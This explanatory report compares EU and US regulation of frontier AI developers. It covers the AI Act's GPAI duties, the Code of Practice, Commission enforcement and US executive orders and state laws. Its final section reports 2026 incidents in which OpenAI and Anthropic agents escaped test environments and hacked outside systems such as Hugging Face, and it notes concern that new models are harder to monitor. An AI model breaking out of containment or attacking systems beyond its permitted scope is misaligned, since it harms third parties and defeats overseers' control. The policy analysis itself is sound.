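# EU and US approaches to regulating frontier AI, and the leverage each has over developers

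## Who builds frontier models, who regulates them, and what leverage means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The European Union (EU) regulates the firms that make these models through its AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Its presidents have relied on orders to federal agencies and promises from companies, while states have passed their own laws. The EU has the more detailed law, but most of the firms are American.

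The term "frontier model" has no legal meaning in the EU. The AI Act instead regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Stricter rules apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The duties fall on the provider, which is the firm that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever that firm has its headquarters.

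### The firms and where they are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of notable AI models. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, breaks the entries down by country. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 50 came from the United States (about 53%), 30 from China and two from Europe (about 2%). One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU's total was one.

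The count is rough. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, partly for their citations or historical significance, so the "notable" models include some that aren't frontier models. A model also counts for a country if even one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. But neither problem could explain a gap of 50 to two.

A few companies account for nearly all of the American total. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, seven from Anthropic, five from Elon Musk's xAI and three from Meta. Google's count includes the work of DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London, so some of the work counted as American happens in Europe. The best-known developer inside the EU is Mistral AI, in Paris. Chinese firms are much closer rivals to the American companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI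 Index* (2026), Anthropic's best model led the Chinese competition by only 2.7% in March 2026.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) amend and adopt. It also enforces some of them itself. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but not its rules for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the clause that gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over these providers and requires it to entrust enforcement to its AI Office. A national regulator with doubts about a model can ask the Commission to step in.

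The AI Office is small for the job. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone. Pour Demain is an advocate in this debate, having joined an open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

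The US Congress had not passed comprehensive federal AI legislation as of 2 December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress sits from January.

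The president runs the federal departments. The two that matter most here are the Commerce Department, which decides on licences to export advanced chips, and the Justice Department, which can take firms and states to court.

US states also regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants a single national standard, so it has a strong incentive to make the number look large. Not all of these laws concern frontier models; one Utah act from 2025 deals with mental-health chatbots. California's SB 53 does cover frontier models, and it requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to Stanford HAI's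 *Policy and Governance* (2026).

### Regulations, orders, state statutes and promises

The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest form of EU legislation. *Regulation*, a page on the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, explains that a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments don't have to pass laws to bring it into effect. A regulation addresses categories of persons, such as "providers", and never a named company.

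Undoing a regulation takes another EU law or a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which is slow, but perhaps faster than it sounds. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026 according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the rules for providers of GPAI models. A GPAI provider that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

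An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a report for Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Its force over private firms therefore depends in practice on the underlying statute. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 could make developers report on very large training runs because it drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. Without such a statute, an order can direct officials but can only encourage companies. A firm that defies an agency acting under an order faces whatever penalty the underlying statute provides, which may be none.

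A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, and courts can strike down executive orders.

A state statute binds the parties it names, usually companies that do business in the state. In most cases the state's attorney general sues over a breach. Under SB 53 the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, far less than 3% of a large developer's turnover. The legislature can repeal the statute, a court can find it unconstitutional, and Congress can displace it through pre-emption, the rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

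It is disputed whether a president can do the same alone. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He seems to be right on the narrow legal point, since the order itself relies on lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money. Pressure can still work without pre-emption. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. It is harder to say whether the lawsuits caused the change.

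A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. It binds only the company that makes it, and the company can drop it. In July 2023, seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. A firm that skipped the tests would have faced public embarrassment and perhaps a complaint from officials.

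The EU also has a voluntary document, the Code of Practice of July 2025, but it works differently because it is backed by a statute, the AI Act. Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Providers that decline to sign must still comply and show it some other way.

### Two sources of leverage

These instruments do little unless refusing to comply harms the developer. Leverage here means the ability to change a developer's conduct by making refusal worse for it than compliance. A government can get leverage from control over access to a market, or from jurisdiction over the developer's staff, computers and money.

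The first source of leverage is market access, which the EU can use even against a developer with no staff or servers in Europe. Northgate Models, an invented firm, has all its staff and servers in Denver. It has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion a year and makes $1 billion a year in profit from European customers. The Commission tells Northgate to run extra safety tests that would cost $200 million a year. If Northgate refuses and keeps selling in Europe, it risks a fine of up to $300 million (3% of turnover) and an order to take its model off the market. If it leaves Europe, it loses the $1 billion a year. Running the tests is the cheapest option, so Northgate complies.

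If the tests instead cost $1.2 billion a year, leaving would be cheaper for Northgate than complying, so it could leave. This kind of leverage is limited to roughly what the market is worth to the firm, so a firm that expects to gain little from Europe is hard to influence at all.

A developer cannot escape a country's jurisdiction by giving up its customers there. Larkspur Systems, another invented company, develops its models in Seattle, runs them in data centres in Oregon and keeps its money in New York banks. If Congress ordered every developer on American soil to carry out the same tests, the law would apply to Larkspur even if it turned away every American customer, because a court could still fine the company, freeze its accounts and summon its executives. To escape, Larkspur would have to move abroad, which would mean persuading its engineers to emigrate, keeping its investors or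 finding new ones, and building new data centres. US export controls, which restrict the supply of certain goods, software and technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, might even keep it from taking its best chips.

The move would be even harder for real developers, because so much of what they need is in one country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI there in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's policy chapter. These totals cover far more than frontier developers, but they give an idea of what a departing firm would have to replace.

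Jurisdiction, however, is of little use without a rule to enforce. A president who wants a developer to delay a model needs a statute that allows the demand, or else has to ask. The EU is in the opposite position with most American developers. It has written the rule but has to rely mainly on access to its market to enforce it.

In practice, the split is less clear than in the two examples. An American developer with an office in Dublin or servers in Frankfurt has some of its staff or property under European jurisdiction. A state such as California has jurisdiction over the developers based there, but a firm can move to Texas far more cheaply than abroad.

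A withdrawal threat is a developer's statement that it will leave a market, or keep a product out of it, if the authorities adopt or enforce a rule. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. That was a prediction about other companies rather than a withdrawal threat, because no particular firm had committed to leaving.

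A developer can also withdraw partially from a market, by delaying a product there, withholding it or removing features, while continuing to do business. Northgate might release its new model in Europe six months late while keeping its older models on sale. This costs much less than leaving, since most of the revenue keeps coming in. The developer's reason is also harder to judge from outside. A European launch may be late because the developer is protesting a rule, needs time to comply with one, or is short of servers.

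### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on the safety of AI.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of GPAI models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
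- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to fine providers of GPAI models.
- 4 December 2026: The Commission is planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

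## What EU law requires of frontier developers

Northgate Models, the invented Denver firm, plans to train a new model, Juniper, and offer it to European customers. The AI Act applies to Northgate under Article 2 even though the firm is based outside the EU (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### When a model reaches the EU market

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Customers don't have to pay, so a free chatbot counts. A developer also can't avoid the Act by selling an app without releasing the model behind it. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own product and offers that product in the EU.

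Training and testing Juniper in Denver does not place it on the market. The Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. If Northgate never offered Juniper in Europe, it would have no duties under the Act for that model.

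The position is less clear for a model that a developer plans to release in Europe but hasn't yet. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends. So Northgate can't assume that everything it does before launch falls outside EU law. It is harder to say how far the Commission could go in responding to an accident with a model that had only run inside a developer's laboratory.

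Juniper must also be general enough to count as a GPAI model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the rough test in the Commission's guidelines. The model should have taken at least 10^23 floating-point operations to train, be able to generate language, images or video, and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Frontier models easily meet these criteria. A weather model would probably fall outside the definition even if its training took more computation, and a smaller model can still qualify if it is general enough.

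### The 10^25 threshold

Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. Juniper will have 300 billion parameters, and Northgate will train it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This is 180 times the guidelines' figure for a GPAI model and nearly twice the threshold for systemic risk.

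Under Article 51 of the amended Act (European Commission online edition), a model enters the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them.

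Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before the model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. But it's a crude measure. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less accurate guide to ability. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 lets the Commission change it without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

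Only 12 developers have models that have probably crossed the threshold, seven of them American and one European, according to an Epoch AI count cited in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). Nagrath writes for ITIF, a Washington think tank, and argues that the Act falls unfairly on American companies.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires Northgate to notify the Commission within two weeks after Juniper crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that Juniper will cross it. Northgate fixed the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so the two weeks may well start before training does.

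Northgate can contest the classification in the same notification. It must show that Juniper is an exception that, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the arguments aren't good enough, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the stricter tier. A developer that had used an enormous amount of computation to produce a mediocre model might have a case, but Northgate probably wouldn't, because it intends to advertise Juniper as a rival to the best models available.

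The European Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the types of input and output. In its published answers on AI agents (systems that carry out actions as well as producing text), the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A provider must wait at least six months after a designation to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

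### A representative in Europe

Before launch, Northgate must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative might be a law firm in Brussels or a specialist compliance company.

Under Article 54, the AI Office can deal with Northgate's representative instead of Northgate on any question of compliance. If the representative has reason to think that Northgate is breaking its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact inside the EU and may get early warning of a breach, although Northgate's money and servers remain in Colorado.

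### Duties for every GPAI model

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Articles 53 and 55 as amended. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with fewer obligations for those offering open-source models.

Northgate must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested Juniper, including the results of its evaluations, and keep it up to date. The AI Office and national authorities can request this file, but Northgate does not have to publish it. Northgate must also give information to companies that want to build Juniper into their own products. A Lyon firm that makes hospital software, for example, needs to know what the model can and can't do before relying on it.

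The other two duties concern training data. Northgate must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which allows rights holders to reserve their works from automated text and data mining. The policy must include a way to identify and respect those reservations. Northgate must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, following the AI Office's template.

A provider does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so releasing Juniper under such a licence would not exempt Northgate from any of Article 53.

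### Added duties for systemic risk

Because Juniper is above the threshold, Article 55 adds four duties:

- **Evaluation.** Northgate must test the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of it.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
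- **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure of the model, which in this case means a data centre in Denver.

Northgate does not need the Commission's permission to launch. Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, and it does not define "adequate" cybersecurity or set the number of days that counts as undue delay. A developer acting in good faith could read these duties strictly or loosely, and the Commission could later disagree. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice.

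### The Code of Practice

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the current one, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are for all providers of GPAI models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few firms whose models present systemic risk, and it is much the most demanding. If Northgate signs it, the work on Juniper goes roughly like this:

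1. Northgate writes a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it will judge and control systemic risks, and gives the AI Office access to it.
2. It identifies the risks that Juniper might present. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
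3. It analyses each risk by testing Juniper, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it is. Independent outside evaluators normally take part.
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it set in its framework, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.
5. It adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data or training Juniper to refuse certain requests, and protects the weights from theft.
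6. It sends the AI Office a model report with the results of the tests and the reasons for going ahead, normally before launch.
7. After launch, it monitors the model, updates the report and notifies the AI Office of serious incidents. It has two days from learning of its model's involvement for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

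These steps are much more specific than Article 55. Northgate still largely controls the crucial one, because it writes the criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether Juniper meets them. The AI Office can question the criteria, but the Code contains no fixed figure that the Office could cite.

The Code's safety chapter also has several measures on a model's autonomy and its use as an agent, which the Commission lists in its answers on agents. The Act has no separate category for agents, so Northgate's duties for an agent that runs on Juniper come mainly from the ordinary rules for models and AI systems.

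The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance. In its July 2025 announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the firm's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

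Signing the Code does not give a provider immunity. Under Articles 53 and 55, only harmonised standards (formal European technical standards) create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and providers can rely on the Code until such standards exist. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. A court could not punish a signatory for ignoring the Code, but the signatory would lose its main evidence that it was complying with the Act.

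### Who signed, and who didn't

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). On 9 September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The list includes no explanation for the lower number, and the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on the list, so most of the best-known Western developers had accepted the whole Code. None of the large Chinese developers was on it.

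(The figure of more than 180 signatories, in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission states that the company must therefore demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means. When xAI announced its decision in July 2025, it called the copyright provisions an overreach and described other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation.

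Meta has not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was right that some of the Code's details go beyond the Act, which sets no five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. But the Code cannot add to the duties of a company that hasn't signed it. Perhaps Meta's more realistic worry is that the Commission will unofficially judge all developers by the Code.

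Meta's legal duties are the same as OpenAI's. Articles 53 and 55 require a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta may choose its own methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate without relying on a document the Commission has already accepted. For most developers, that is probably more work than signing the code.

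### From a request for information to a ban

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's explanation of what changed on 2 August 2026, describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as an option for cases where discussions are not enough.

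A case can start with a complaint from a company that uses the model. If the Lyon firm that builds on Juniper believed that Northgate had broken Articles 53 to 55, it could use the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Suppose the firm reports that Juniper helps users break into hospital networks, and the AI Office is then not satisfied with Northgate's answers.

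The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the developer has to supply and by when, and mention the fines for false or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

If the documents don't settle whether Northgate is complying, the AI Office can evaluate Juniper under *Article 92* of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate Juniper to investigate a systemic risk, without first having to show that the documents were insufficient. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

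The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules of July 2026, gives the Commission broad powers to demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that Northgate's own employees have. The Commission can also require Northgate to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a developer that could watch the tests could prepare for them. Northgate can object to an expert who lacks independence, for instance because of recent contracts with a competitor.

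If the evaluation confirms the problem, the European Commission can act under *Article 93*. It can request that Northgate mitigate the risk, provided that the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that Northgate restrict Juniper's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Northgate can offer commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

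Northgate can't simply decline a request under Article 93, because ignoring it is itself a ground for a fine. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation, while the clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this oddly lets the Commission request the harsher measure with less preparation. A court would probably expect the Commission to justify a withdrawal at least as carefully as mitigation, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

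In an emergency, the procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer whose model was kept off the market might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act doesn't contain.

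Recall is also less effective once a model's weights are public. Northgate runs Juniper on its own servers and can cut off European users within minutes. If it had published the weights, people all over Europe would have copies, and no request under Article 93 could retrieve them all.

### The fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a provider, intentionally or negligently, does any of the following:

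- infringes the Act's provisions on GPAI models;
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it misleadingly;
- refuses access for an evaluation;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

A fine can therefore come at the start of this long process as well as at the end. Northgate could incur one by sending false documents, even if Juniper turned out to be harmless.

The maximum is the higher of two amounts, where T is the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

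maximum fine = max(3% × T, €15 million)

The cap on fines is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million. Above that, it rises with the turnover of the whole company, including parts that have nothing to do with AI.

Nagrath objects to this. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was running at about $13 billion a year. Three per cent of the total is about $8.5 billion, or roughly 65% of a year's AI revenue. The objection has some force for a company like Microsoft, but much less for OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. A cap based on AI revenue alone would also be easy to manipulate, since a large firm has a lot of freedom to decide which of its sales count as AI. The fines of up to 7% of turnover that Nagrath's article also mentions are for prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, and don't apply to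 breaches of the GPAI duties.

A firm's fine may be lower than the cap, because the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Before it decides, the Commission must send Northgate its preliminary findings. Northgate then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes, and can see the documents behind the findings. Once the Commission has decided, Northgate can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

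Waiting is unlikely to help a developer much. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in court does not count.

### Older models

Juniper has to comply from its first day on the European market. Article 111 of the Act, whose amended text is reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If Northgate launched an earlier model in Europe in May 2025 and Juniper in November 2026, it could sell both for several months under different obligations. It would have to publish a summary of Juniper's training data at launch, but would have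 until August 2027 to publish one for the older model.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The delay gives them time to reconstruct records they may never have kept, such as where the training data came from. It matters less for frontier models, because developers replace their best models every few months. By August 2027, a model from before August 2025 will be at least two years old, and most of its users will probably have moved to a newer one that had to comply from the start.

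## How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers over providers of GPAI models, the European Commission mostly sent companies requests for information, which don't accuse them of anything. By 4 December 2026 it had announced no formal proceedings against a named company, no findings of a breach and no fines under the AI Act's rules for these models.

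The Commission does have a formal case over generative AI under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. According to Help Net Security, it opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images from the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform.

### The August requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, just after two developers had disclosed serious accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 31 July, officials said both companies had told the Commission before the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would "follow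 up more formally".

The Commission sent its first requests for information in the last week of August, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. He is well placed to know, as a partner at a firm that represents GPAI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, published that weekend.

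Sources also disagree about the number of recipients. The Commission gave a total of more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv and Mondaq instead count more than 30 companies for the copyright questions alone. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so the combined number is probably 30 or slightly more.

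The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on Virkkunen's later remarks, that the Commission also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

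The Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. A small company could therefore receive a request for not answering an earlier email, while large companies were chosen because their models were powerful.

Mätzler writes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The Commission can also make a request by formal decision, which puts more pressure on the company. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a developer doesn't answer the first, and a developer that ignores the second risks a fine. Article 101 of the Act doesn't make this distinction, so a developer that ignores even a simple request might be fined.

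Some requests may have been stricter. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa, says that the Commission had asked several Chinese firms "verbindlich" (bindingly) for information. This may be loose wording, since Mätzler mentions no formal decisions.

### The questions about escaped agents

The Commission first named recipients on 9 October, when Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily handed over were insufficient. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, so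 it was "investigating" the companies only in the everyday sense.

The Commission may not have sent anything new in October. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. Some of the October coverage may therefore describe those letters, with two of the recipients now named. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, dates the questions about the incidents to October. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, quotes Virkkunen telling reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent those questions "last Friday", which would be 6 November.

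Virkkunen's date is more convincing because she was speaking on the record only a few days later. It also fits KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), which counts two requests to each company. The first would be the August letter and the second the questions about the incidents.

This second request was much more specific. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

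Virkkunen said in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture. She added that other developers had also had incidents. According to Punto Informatico, she had mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and some of the independent organisations that test models at a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October. In Lisbon, however, she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of questions about incidents.

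The Commission has confirmed that both companies replied. The date, 24 November, is less certain because it comes from KultureGeek, a small French technology site.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts could be true, since officials can prepare a case while assessing the replies and still decide to drop it.

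### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Any case would have to deal with an awkward question, because the accidents happened during tests. Lawyers who think that the Act doesn't apply can argue as follows:

1. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market.
2. The agents attacked outside systems during tests.
3. The developers had not yet placed the models in those tests on the market.
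4. The Act's duties therefore didn't apply to the tests or to what went wrong in them.

The first premise rests on Article 2 of the Act, and nobody seems to dispute the second. The third depends on the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The premise looks sound for that model, but Boursorama describes an agent built on two OpenAI models. If a developer tests a model that it already sells in Europe, it can't easily rely on a pre-release exemption.

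The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out. An agent loose on the internet is certainly operating in the real world. But a company could argue that it designed the test for a closed environment and that a laboratory test doesn't become a field test because it went wrong, and a court might well agree.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico makes a different argument. The official accepts that the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but argues that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face.

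This argument is hard to find in the Act's text. The Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers isn't a commercial release. The closest support is probably Article 3's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition is about which risks a provider has to manage and doesn't bring new models under the Act.

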